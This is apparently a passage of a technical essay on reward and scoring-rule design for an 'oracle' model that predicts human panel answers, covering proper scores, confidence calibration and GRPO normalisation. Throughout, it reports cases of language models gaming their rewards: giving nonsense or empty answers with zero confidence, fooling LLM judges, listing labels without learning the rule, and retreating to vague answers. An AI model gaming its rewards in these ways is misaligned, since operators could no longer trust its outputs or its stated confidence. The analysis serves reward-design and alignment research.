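This is positive only when q is greater than t, so the model should answer when it is more than t confident and otherwise decline for zero points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for the middle case, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

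With a threshold of 0.5, the answer "flood damage" would have an expected score of 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, so the oracle should decline to answer. This holds even if it can explain exactly why the bridge closed, because its confidence here is the probability that its answer matches the panel's.

Later work found that models don't reliably follow a threshold stated in the question. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with the threshold in the prompt. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention or leave it unchanged. The models seem to have responded to the mention of abstaining and ignored the stakes.

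An oracle would train on the penalty as well as read about it, but even that may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt to train a model this way failed. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question, compares each reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, a larger penalty moves the wrong answers further below the average but increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. After the division, a penalty of 9 points has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

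He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. Their smaller model then declined about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at a threshold of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose with the threshold, from about 68% to 81%, but fell short of the intended 90%.

### When the human answer is "don't know"

Kalai and colleagues' argument relies on "I don't know" always scoring zero. That isn't true when the scorer compares the oracle's answer with a human one, because people sometimes answer "I don't know" too. On the bridge question, "don't know" earns 0.25 points, more than "corrosion" earns. If it were the most common human answer, the oracle would score best by giving it, even if it knew the cause.

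Under exact match, "don't know" can be the modal answer even when few people are ignorant. Suppose 10% of people write "don't know" and the other 90% each explain the closure in their own words. If no two explanations are identical, each counts as a separate answer, so "don't know" is the most common by a wide margin.

When the oracle answers "don't know", a reader can't tell whether it lacks the information or expects people to lack it. Operators could reserve a special code for declining to answer, which always scores zero and is not allowed in human answers. They could also set the reward to zero in every episode where the person writes "don't know", whatever the oracle wrote. The oracle can't influence which episodes those are, so this creates no new way to cheat.

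On the bridge question, dropping the people who don't name a cause would leave 75% of the answers. Of these, 47% blame flood damage and 53% blame corrosion or rust. If a list treats "corrosion" and "rust" as the same answer and the threshold is 0.5, the oracle would now answer "corrosion". But it would be predicting only the answers of people who think they know the cause, and some of them will be overconfident.

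### A scorer with little to exploit

The main advantage of exact match is that the scorer is a few lines of code that anyone can read and test. An oracle can score only by writing the same text as a person who never saw its answer. Flattery and padding don't help, because one extra word makes the match fail. Gupta and Joshi note that the paper introducing PRIME, a method for training reasoning models, calls exact match unhackable. Huang and colleagues' training runs give this some support, since models learned to fool several of the language models that checked their answers, but not the rule-based program.

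The advantage depends on a strict comparison. If the scorer only checks that the human answer appears somewhere in the oracle's answer, the oracle can write "flood damage, corrosion, rust, don't know" and score a point every time. Gupta and Joshi describe a real case in which a simple program was supposed to reward models for working out a logical rule, but tested only whether they had labelled the examples correctly. One model learned to list the labels without finding any rule, and did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

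Repairs add code, which can introduce more mistakes. For example, the checker with the 0.01% tolerance crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the rewritten answers in Xin's audit. It seems better to restrict how people and the oracle may answer than to write a cleverer program to interpret their answers.

Exact match is enough when answers have one standard form, such as yes/no, choices from a complete list, whole numbers or dates in a fixed format, and the reader only wants to know the most common answer. It can also work for short free text when one meaning is much more common than any other. If 80% of people blamed corrosion and split evenly between two words for it, each word would have 40%, and no other answer could have more than 20%. Exact match doesn't work for longer explanations, because two people who agree completely will almost never write the same sentence.

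## Probabilities over a fixed list of answers

Under exact match, the oracle can give only one answer. If the operators list the possible answers in advance, the oracle can instead give each one a probability, and a strictly proper score will reward it for reporting its actual estimate of how common each answer is. On the bridge question, it would report 35% for "flood damage", 22% for "corrosion", 18% for "rust" and 25% for "don't know". A reader can then add the probabilities for "corrosion" and "rust".

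### Three scores that reward honesty

From here on, q_k is the share of people who would give answer k, and p_k is the probability the oracle reports for it. H is still the human answer, so p_H is the probability the oracle gave to what the person actually wrote. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, describe three classic scores:

- logarithmic: S = ln p_H
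- Brier: S = 2p_H − Σ_k p_k²
- spherical: S = p_H / √(Σ_k p_k²)

The logarithmic score depends only on p_H. The Brier score also subtracts the sum of the squared probabilities, which is larger when the oracle concentrates its report on a few answers, and the spherical score divides p_H by the square root of that sum. Glenn Brier published his score in 1950. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

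Here is what three different reports on the bridge question would earn on average:

| Report | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true shares | −1.36 | 0.266 | 0.516 |
| 25% for each answer | −1.39 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 100% for "flood damage" | −∞ | −0.300 | 0.350 |

The true shares do best under every rule. Nobody could do better than an average of 0.266 on this question, because people disagree about it. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, warn that raw Brier scores combine a forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the event, so they use prediction-market prices as a baseline. Operators who audit an oracle would also need a baseline.

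The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines. Average the score over the people who might answer:

Σ_k q_k (2p_k − Σ_j p_j²) = 2 Σ_k q_k p_k − Σ_k p_k²,

because the shares q_k add up to 1. Then add and subtract Σ_k q_k² to get

Σ_k q_k² − Σ_k (p_k − q_k)².

The oracle can't change the first sum. The second is a sum of squares, which is zero if p_k = q_k for every answer and positive otherwise, so the honest report is better than any other. Putting everything on "flood damage" gives squares that add up to 0.566, for a total of 0.266 − 0.566 = −0.30.

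### Building a score from a convex function

All three scores come from the same construction. Take a strictly convex function G, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere, so that a flat surface touching it at one point lies below it at every other point. Write ∇G for its gradient (its slope in each direction) and e_H for the report that gives 100% to the human answer. The score is

S(p, H) = G(p) + ∇G(p) · (e_H − p).

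The oracle's average score over the people who might answer is G(p) + ∇G(p) · (q − p). This is the height at q of the flat surface tangent to G at p. Since that surface never rises above G, the average score is at most G(q), which the oracle gets only by reporting p = q.

The Brier score comes from G(p) = Σp_k², the logarithmic score from G(p) = Σp_k ln p_k, and the spherical score from G(p) = √(Σp_k²). Waghmare and Ziegel trace the result for finite lists to work by John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971. Conversely, every proper score that meets some mild conditions has this form.

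Armstrong and O'Rourke use the version for a single number. If F is the quantity the oracle predicts, o is its prediction and g is a strictly convex function with slope g′, their score is

S_g = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

The average score is now the height of a tangent line at the mean of F, so the oracle does best by reporting the mean. With g(o) = o², the score equals F² − (F − o)². The oracle can't affect F², so this is equivalent to a squared-error penalty. But if half the panel expects the bridge to stay closed for 2 weeks and half expects 10, the best report is a misleading 6 weeks, which nobody expects. Probabilities over a list of durations would show both groups.

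Because of convexity, the oracle also scores higher on average when it learns more about the panel. Suppose the panel is equally likely to come from either of two offices, and 90% of people in one office would answer yes to a question, compared with 10% in the other. An oracle that doesn't know which office it is facing does best to report 50%, which gives an average Brier score of 0.50. An oracle that works out which office it is can report 90% or 10% accordingly, and averages 0.82.

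Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *AlphaBet* that under any strictly proper score, a forecaster's shortfall splits into a part due to missing evidence and a part due to misreporting what its evidence supports. They trained a language model to search the news and forecast events from a prediction market, with the Brier score as its reward. Its squared error on new events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. When several models forecast from fixed sets of articles, the articles that the trained model had found lowered every model's error by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model's error was about 0.06 lower than the original model's, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better reporting.

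### Where the rules differ

Every strictly proper score has the same best report, but the operators' choice of score still matters because no trained oracle is perfect and the scores differ in which mistakes they penalize heavily.

Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 possible answers. Applied to a panel, 90.1% of people give one answer, and 0.1% give each of the other 99. Suppose the oracle reports 100% for the common answer. Its average Brier score is 0.802, compared with 0.812 if it reported the true percentages. It loses only 0.0001 under the spherical score, but an infinite amount under the logarithmic score, because someone will eventually give an answer to which it assigned 0%.

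An oracle that had no information and gave each of the 100 answers 1% would average −4.6 under the logarithmic score, which is better than the overconfident oracle's average. Under the Brier score, the overconfident oracle does better, and the uninformed one scores 0.01. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

The Brier score penalizes errors of the same absolute size equally. On a yes/no question, reporting 51% when the true share is 50% gets the same penalty as reporting 0.1% when the true share is 1.1%. The logarithmic score penalizes the second error about 80 times as much as the first. This is useful if readers want to know about rare answers, for instance because only one person in a hundred knows the real cause of something. However, under the logarithmic score a single careless or joking reply can outweigh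 the rewards from many ordinary episodes.

The scores also differ in *locality*. A score is local if it depends only on the probability the oracle assigned to the answer the person gave. With three or more possible answers, the only strictly proper local scores are the logarithmic score and rescaled versions of it. Suppose two oracles both give "flood damage" 35%, but the first splits the rest evenly among the remaining answers and the second puts it all on "rust". If the person writes "flood damage", both get −1.05 under the logarithmic score, but under the Brier score the first gets 0.44 and the second gets 0.16. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) prefers local scores for other reasons, but concedes that locality alone doesn't determine which score to use.

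If the programmer forgets to check that the probabilities add up to 100%, an oracle can give every answer 100% and get a perfect logarithmic score every time. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, because the proof above holds even when the reported probabilities don't add up to 100%.

**Floors.** Designers usually set a lower limit to keep the logarithmic score from becoming infinite. When Ye and colleagues trained with this score, their program treated any p_H below 0.1% as 0.1%. They prove that the resulting score is not proper. If an answer's true share is 0.05%, the oracle can report zero for it without lowering its score, then move the 0.05% to an answer where it raises the expected score.

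*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) stopped rewards from falling below −5. Applied to ln p_H, that limit would score any p_H below about 0.67% as if it were 0.67%. In the example with 100 answers, an honest oracle would then average −0.59, while an oracle that ignored the 99 rare answers and reported 100% for the common one would get a better average, −0.50.

Applying the limit to the whole forecast is safer. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained on yes/no questions and clipped every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it. A forecast of 0% then gets the same score as 0.1%, so exaggerating neither raises nor lowers the score. This keeps the score proper, but not strictly proper at the extremes. The Brier score needs no floor because it never falls below −1.

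### What happens in training

Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring rule affects what a model learns. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events under five rewards and kept everything else the same. Two of the rewards came from the beta family of proper scores, which lets a designer choose where errors count most. One emphasised low probabilities and the other probabilities near 50%.

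The researchers made 8,041 yes/no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, and kept 965 of them for testing. The model saw only articles from before each question's cutoff date. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Reward used in training | Logarithmic score | Squared error | Calibration error |
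|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta, low probabilities | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta, near 50% | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| None (original model) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

Every reward improved the model, and the logarithmic and Brier rewards each did best on their own measure. But the gap in squared error between those two is too small to rely on. When the researchers trained three more times with each, the logarithmic reward had a slightly lower average squared error (0.1651 against 0.1662) and kept its lead in calibration (0.043 against 0.066).

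The two rewards consistently left different kinds of error. In a statistical breakdown, the models trained on the Brier score used more relevant information, while those trained on the logarithmic score had less bias and less random noise. Averaging several forecasts removes some of the noise, so operators who can do that might prefer the Brier score.

The reward that emphasised probabilities near 50% did worst. One possible reason is that only about 28% of the events happened, so many of the best forecasts were low, and this reward barely distinguishes one low forecast from another.

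The study used one model and one set of questions, and it didn't tune the training settings for each reward. Each question had only two possible answers, whereas the logarithmic and Brier scores differ most on long lists with many rare answers. The results suggest operators can use either score for short lists.

### Who writes the list, and what it leaves out

Somebody will eventually give an answer that isn't on the list. An "other" category handles these answers and keeps the scoring rule proper, as long as every human answer belongs to exactly one category and the oracle's report doesn't affect the sorting. The oracle predicts the share of people who will fall into "other", just as it does for each listed answer. However, a reader learns very little from a report of 60% for "other".

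Leaving "don't know" off the list can make the oracle misreport. Suppose the list contains only the three causes, and the scorer handles "don't know" by setting p_H to zero in the Brier formula. The oracle's probabilities must add up to 100%, but only 75% of people name a cause. Its best-scoring report spreads the missing 25 points evenly, which gives 43% for "flood damage", 30% for "corrosion" and 26% for "rust". The true shares among people who name a cause are 47%, 29% and 24%. The oracle would report these shares if the scorer skipped episodes where the person answers "don't know".

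Letting the oracle write the list is a worse mistake. Honest reporting still maximizes its expected Brier score for any given list, but that expected score is Σq_k², which rises when answers are merged. The four answers about the bridge give 0.266. A list with only "names a cause" and "don't know" gives 0.625, and a list whose only entry is "gives some answer" gives a perfect 1, although the oracle's honest report would then be useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke have people fix the list in their low-bandwidth design, which is the right rule here too. A separate program could also write the list, provided that its reward doesn't depend on the score.

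### Ranks, prizes and bonuses

Operators may want to adjust the score before turning it into a reward. Waghmare and Ziegel identify two harmless changes: multiplying the score by a positive constant and adding an amount that depends only on the human answer. Most other changes affect which report is best.

Even a change that keeps scores in the same order within each episode can do this. For example, an operator who dislikes negative rewards might use e^S in place of the logarithmic score S. Since e^(ln p_H) = p_H, the reward is now the probability the oracle gave the human answer. An honest report on the bridge earns 0.266 on average, but putting all the probability on "flood damage" earns 0.35, so the oracle again has the incentive it had under exact match.

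Bonuses for particular answers cause a different distortion. Suppose the operators care more about people who name a cause, and double the oracle's score whenever someone names one. The oracle then does best by reporting probabilities as if there were twice as many of those people. If the true share of "don't know" is 25%, it reports 14%.

**Prizes.** Suppose two oracles forecast the answers about the bridge, and the one with the higher score takes the whole reward. If the first reports the true shares, the second can take 3 points from "rust" and give 1 point to each of the other answers. Its report scores slightly lower on average, but it wins whenever the person writes anything except "rust", which is 82% of the time. Turning scores into ranks has the same effect, because ranking discards the size of the difference between scores. The competition Hudson proposed avoids this by subtracting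 the other predictors' average score, which a predictor's own report doesn't change.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use ranks in their low-bandwidth design, where the oracle picks one company from a list and earns more the higher its stock finishes. This rewards a choice, so properness in the sense used here doesn't apply. But the oracle still may not answer the question the operators had in mind. Out of five companies, one sure to finish second earns 0.75 points, while one with a 40% chance of finishing first and a 60% chance of finishing last earns 0.40 on average. An oracle asked for the best performer would therefore name the company that is sure to finish second.

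Betting returns are a milder case. Yang and colleagues calculate how much money a model would make by using its forecasts to bet a fixed stake on each event at market prices. The bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the market price. If the price implies 50%, forecasts of 60% and 100% lead to the same bet and the same return. An honest forecast still maximises the expected return, but so does an exaggerated one on the same side of the price, so the score is proper but not strictly proper.

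### Rewards normalised during training

A strictly proper scorer isn't enough if the training method then changes the score. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a step that He and colleagues had to remove.

Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average is harmless. With G reports in a group, it multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G without changing its direction. The division causes the problem, because it discards the size of the differences between groups, just as it discarded the size of the penalties for wrong answers.

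Under a proper score, those sizes give the oracle a reason to report its true probabilities. Let σ_k be the standard deviation of the scores in a group when the human answer is k. Ye and colleagues show that in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation pushes the oracle towards reporting probabilities proportional to q_k/σ_k instead of q_k (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero). Suppose 70% of people would answer yes, and the standard deviation is twice as large when somebody answers no. The division then pushes the oracle towards reporting a probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3/2), or about 82%, for yes.

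In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that this error reinforces itself. As the forecasts move above 50%, scores vary even more when the answer is no, so the division further weakens the penalty for overconfidence. In their simulation, a model with a logarithmic reward could report any probability from 1% to 99%. It ended up reporting 1% for every event less likely than not and 99% for the rest, but its forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated when the division was removed.

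They also trained a small language model to predict the results of gene experiments. Its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was almost identical, at 67% and 68%, so operators who checked only accuracy would have missed the fault.

With more than two possible answers, the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one answer to another. In Ye and colleagues' training runs, it made forecasts too extreme under both the Brier and logarithmic rewards.

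The fault may have affected earlier conclusions. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, the models settled on forecasting 50% for everything, and Levy attributed this in the thesis to the randomness of single outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted keeping the division and said it weakened those results. Scoring each report against many human answers would reduce the randomness and the distortion, because σ_k would depend less on who happened to answer. But leaving out the division has no drawback, and if the rewards are then too small, the operators can multiply them all by the same constant.

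## One free-text answer with a stated confidence

A fixed list works only if somebody can think of the answers in advance. Without a list, the oracle can write a single answer in its own words and state how likely it is to match the human answer. On the bridge question, it might write "corrosion, 40%". The scorer decides whether the two answers match, then compares the stated confidence with the result.

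Let x be the oracle's answer, o its stated confidence, and q the share of people whose answers match x. Let m be 1 if the human answer matches x and 0 otherwise. Suppose for now that the scorer treats "corrosion" and "rust" as the same answer and all other answers as different. Then "corrosion" matches the answers of 40% of people, "flood damage" 35%, and "don't know" 25%.

### The zero-confidence exploit

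The obvious score is the Brier score for a yes/no event, −(o − m)². It is strictly proper, so whatever answer the oracle has written, its best confidence is q. But the oracle also chooses the answer. With an honest confidence, it averages −q(1 − q), which is −0.24 for "corrosion". If it writes "moonlight", which nobody on the panel would write, and honestly states a confidence of zero, it scores 0 every time, which is the highest score available.

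Language models learn to do this. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained to answer questions accurately and kept training it with this score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to 0%, and it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) got the same result with a smaller model, whose accuracy was below 0.1% on all four sets of questions.

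One remedy is to stop the confidence score from influencing the answer. When Damani and colleagues applied the score only to the part of the output where the model discusses and states its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The other remedy is to change the score so that it is higher for a better answer.

### A convex function that also rises

Armstrong and O'Rourke do this by reusing their score for a single number, with m as the number to predict:

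S = g(o) + (m − o)g′(o).

As before, g is convex, so the best confidence is o = q. The second term then averages zero, which leaves an average score of g(q). If g is also increasing, g(q) is larger for answers that match more people's answers. The oracle therefore does best by giving the most common answer and stating its true probability.

The simplest choice is g(o) = o², which has slope 2o. The score is then

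- for a match: o² + (1 − o)2o = 1 − (1 − o)²
- for no match: o² − 2o² = −o²

and its average over the people who might answer is

q(2o − o²) − (1 − q)o² = 2qo − o² = q² − (o − q)².

An honest oracle earns q², and misreporting costs it the square of the error. The two scores compare as follows on the bridge question:

| Answer | Honest confidence | Ordinary Brier score | Score with g(o) = o² |
|---|---|---|---|
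| "corrosion" | 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| "flood damage" | 35% | −0.23 | 0.12 |
| "don't know" | 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| "moonlight" | 0% | 0 | 0 |

"Corrosion" now scores highest and "moonlight" lowest. But exaggerating confidence is worse than writing nonsense, since "corrosion" with a stated confidence of 90% averages −0.09.

The ordinary Brier score has the same form with g(o) = o² − o. This function is convex, so the oracle does best by stating its true confidence. But g decreases until o reaches one half, so below that point less popular answers score higher. Giving the oracle an extra point for a match adds o to g, which becomes o² and no longer decreases.

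Damani and colleagues built the reward as one point for a match minus (o − m)². Chandak and colleagues derived the same reward from the Brier score for a list, 2p_H − Σp_k². If the oracle gives probability o to its own answer and zero to every other, this formula becomes 2o − o² for a match and −o² otherwise. Damani and colleagues describe the reward as accuracy plus a Brier score, while Chandak and colleagues call it a Brier score.

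If several people answer, the operators can replace m with the share of them whose answers match the oracle's. The score is a straight-line function of m, so the resulting score equals the average of the individual scores.

### Which other rewards work

Tan and colleagues worked out which pairs of rewards, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, encourage both accuracy and honest confidence. In the notation used here, g must be convex and never decrease. Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition is almost the same, but it doesn't allow flat stretches.

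They also show that these rewards are equivalent, apart from constants, to averaging Kalai and colleagues' proposed penalties over many confidence thresholds. Stating a confidence of 40% is like answering at every threshold below 40% and declining to answer at every threshold above it. The oracle gains by answering at thresholds below its true confidence q and loses by answering at thresholds above it, so it should state exactly q. With g(o) = o², a threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), so low thresholds count most.

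The logarithmic score is harder to repair. With one point added for a match, the reward is 1 + ln o for a match and ln(1 − o) otherwise. An honest oracle that answers "corrosion" averages −0.27, while one that writes nonsense with a confidence close to zero averages about 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that an answer needs about a 65% chance of being right to beat nonsense. Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus solves this completely, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit. However, Tan and colleagues note that giving the logarithmic part a weight of about 0.19 and keeping stated confidences between roughly 0.5% and 99.5% is enough.

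Damani and colleagues tested the unrepaired version on a game that resembles predicting a panel's answers. A model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw and state its confidence. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and state zero confidence. Under the logarithmic reward, it learned to answer −1 almost every time. Under the reward with g(o) = o², it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02.

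On real questions the damage can be partial. Tan and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing two passages at random from each question. This made some questions much harder. The table shows the model's accuracy after training under four rewards, including one that doubled the Brier penalty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
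|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Accuracy and logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Accuracy and doubled Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Accuracy and Brier penalty, g(o) = o² | 63% | 42% | 20% |

With the doubled penalty, a nonsense answer has a higher expected reward than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right, so the model gave nonsense answers mostly to questions that were hard for it. On the original HotpotQA questions, with no passages removed, the same reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. An audit that used only questions that are easy for the model could therefore miss the problem. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained a larger model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic reward. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the reward with g(o) = o².

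### Training on questions with known answers

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight passages. A third of the questions came with both passages needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model had to notice when it lacked information. The scorer used exact string matching. A second experiment used 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. In both, they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

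| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Accuracy alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| g(o) = o² | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Rewarding honest confidence lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model trained on accuracy alone stated a confidence above 90% for nearly every HotpotQA answer, so its confidence gave almost no indication of whether an answer was right.

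The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of question. On six datasets that the HotpotQA models had not trained on, the calibration error was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with a reward for accuracy alone and 0.40 for the original model. An average error of 21 percentage points still makes the stated confidence unreliable, so operators would need to train the oracle on questions like those they plan to ask.

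The researchers also tried giving a model half a point for declining to answer. The model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, probably because this reward trains a model only to distinguish confidence above one half from confidence below it.

An operator can check for some errors without any human answers. If the oracle answers the same question many times and its answers are mutually exclusive, its confidences in the different answers should total at most 100%. For the model trained with g(o) = o², the confidences totaled about 100% on HotpotQA but more on unfamiliar questions.

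### Training on news forecasts

Chandak and colleagues used the same reward for open-ended forecasts. They used language models to write questions from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, and kept about 52,000 questions with short answers, mostly names and places. One question was which country would host the COP30 climate conference in November 2025. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on these questions and 2,000 yes/no questions from a forecasting site, and called the result OpenForecaster. They used a smaller language model to check whether OpenForecaster's answers matched the real outcomes.

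Before the final training run, they compared three rewards on 207 questions from July 2025:

- **Accuracy alone.** The model became so overconfident that its average score under g(o) = o² was negative, so it would have done better by stating zero confidence every time.
- **The score with g(o) = o².** Calibration improved and accuracy rose, but less than it could have. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.
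- **The same score plus another point for a match.** The model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. It was more accurate than under the second reward and scored equally well on the confidence measure.

"Unknown" was never the best answer under the second reward, but guessing was barely better. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, and one with a 5% chance earns 0.0025. This difference is so small that it provides little training signal for choosing the better guess. With the extra point, g(o) becomes o² + o, and the same two guesses earn 0.11 and about 0.05. This function is also convex and increasing, so honest reporting is still optimal.

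Damani and colleagues probably had no such trouble because their model could answer most of its questions. Forecasting the news is much harder, and OpenForecaster got only 33% of its 302 final test questions right. An oracle may face the same difficulty when people's answers vary widely, because even the most common answer may match only a few of them. The extra point therefore seems worth including.

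The model also learned to be less sure when it was wrong. When asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025 (the correct answer was India), it first answered South Korea with 85% confidence. Partway through training, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence, and later a wrong answer with 30%. Its score rose from −0.72 to −0.36 and then to −0.09, although it never answered correctly.

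Each question in these two projects had one reference answer, so the model's uncertainty came from what it didn't know. With a panel, uncertainty also comes from people disagreeing. The proof covers both kinds of uncertainty, and the game with random draws suggests training can work for the second kind too.

### What a single answer leaves out

A reader who sees "corrosion, 40%" doesn't know that another 35% of people would blame flood damage. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trained models to list several different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward gives one point for every correct answer and subtracts the average squared error of the confidences. The oracle does best by listing the most common answers with their true probabilities, so if it could list three answers about the bridge, it would report all three groups.

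In a test on medical cases with one or more plausible diagnoses, a model trained to list three diagnoses named an average of 0.77 correct ones per case, compared with 0.65 for a single-answer model that answered three times. It also used less than half as much text. However, its first diagnosis was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. An operator who only needs the most common answer might therefore prefer to train the model to give a single answer.

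### Gaming the level of detail

So far, the scorer has treated "corrosion" and "flood damage" as different answers. Suppose it also counts a general answer as a match whenever the person's answer is an example of it. "Physical damage" now matches the 75% of people who blamed flood damage, corrosion or rust. An honest oracle earns 0.75², or 0.56, for "physical damage" and 0.16 for "corrosion", so it will give the vague answer.

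This is the same fault that let "structural damage" win under exact match with overlapping aliases, but squaring makes it worse. The vague answer used to earn 1.9 times as much as "corrosion" and now earns 3.5 times as much. Checking the oracle's calibration wouldn't reveal the problem, because 75% is the correct confidence for "physical damage".

This is an old difficulty in question answering. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* points out that "Virginia", "the United States" and "Earth" are all correct answers to "Where was George Washington born?", but only the first is particularly useful.

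Models drift towards safe generalities when the reward favours them. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for accuracy and detail. Both measures rose, partly because the model added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Its responses beat the original model's in only 36.9% of comparisons. When the researchers replaced the reward for detail with one for relevance, this rose to 54.4%.

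Another example comes from training models to write formal specifications, which state what a program must do so that software can check it. A specification that requires nothing always passes the check, so it can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* (2026) describes giving these empty specifications a reward of zero.

**Weights for detail.** Operators could instead accept vague answers but give them less credit. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) proposes such a measure for testing models. Each question has several correct answers, ordered from fine to coarse, and a match at level i counts for exp(−λ(i − 1)). A larger λ makes this weight fall faster as answers get coarser.

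If such a weight applies to the oracle's reward only when the answers match, it changes which confidence is best to state. With a weight of one half, an oracle that answers "physical damage" would do best to state 60% instead of 75%. Multiplying the whole score by the weight avoids this, as long as the weight depends only on the oracle's answer. But with a weight of one half, "physical damage" would still earn 0.28, which is more than "corrosion" would earn. "Corrosion" would come out ahead only if the weight were below about 0.28. The right weight would vary by question, and the operators would need to know the answer distribution to set it.

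Readers sometimes want a vague answer. If an oracle can't determine which kind of damage closed the bridge, "physical damage" is more informative than "don't know". In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) used examples built from four models' own uncertainty to train them to give coarser answers about dates and places when their confidence was lower. On other sets of questions, all four gave coarser answers more often when the original model's confidence was low. By contrast, a reward based on loose matching would make an oracle vague even when it could give the details correctly.

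### What should count as a match

As with a list of aliases, the matching relation has to be an equivalence relation, which means it sorts answers into groups that don't overlap. Every answer must match itself, matching must work in both directions, and two answers that match a third must also match each other. In the example above, "physical damage" breaks the last condition because it matches both "flood damage" and "corrosion", which don't match each other. A numerical tolerance breaks it in the same way, so the scorer should still round numbers before comparing them.

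A practical test is whether each answer implies the other. Checking only one direction lets the oracle exploit the scoring. If the person's answer only has to imply the oracle's, a vague answer like "physical damage" beats a specific one. If the oracle's answer only has to imply the person's, the oracle can write "flood damage and corrosion", which implies either cause and also earns 0.56. Checking both directions prevents this, because nobody on the panel wrote anything equivalent to either of those answers.

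The scorer should also compare the answers without seeing the stated confidence. If a language model does the matching and is more likely to declare a match when the stated confidence is high, the oracle can raise q by raising o, and the proof that honesty is optimal no longer holds. Even without this bias, the model will make mistakes, so the oracle will learn to state the probability that the scorer declares a match rather than the probability that the answers actually match.

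A strict relation can split people who basically agree. "Flood damage to the eastern pier" implies "flood damage", but not the reverse, so the two answers would fall into separate groups. If enough people add their own details, "don't know" can become the most common answer again, as it can under exact match. The operators therefore need people to answer at the same level of detail.

### Writing the level of detail into the question

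The simplest way to get comparable answers is to ask for a particular kind of answer. SimpleQA, a factual test described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), required its question writers to do this. They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so they had to ask which city or which company. They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

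A language model can help rewrite vague questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) includes instructions for a model to do this, for example by changing "where" to "in which city and country". Chandak and colleagues attached an expected answer format to each forecasting question. A question about a person might require a full name, and one about a date had to specify whether the answer should be a year, a month or an exact day.

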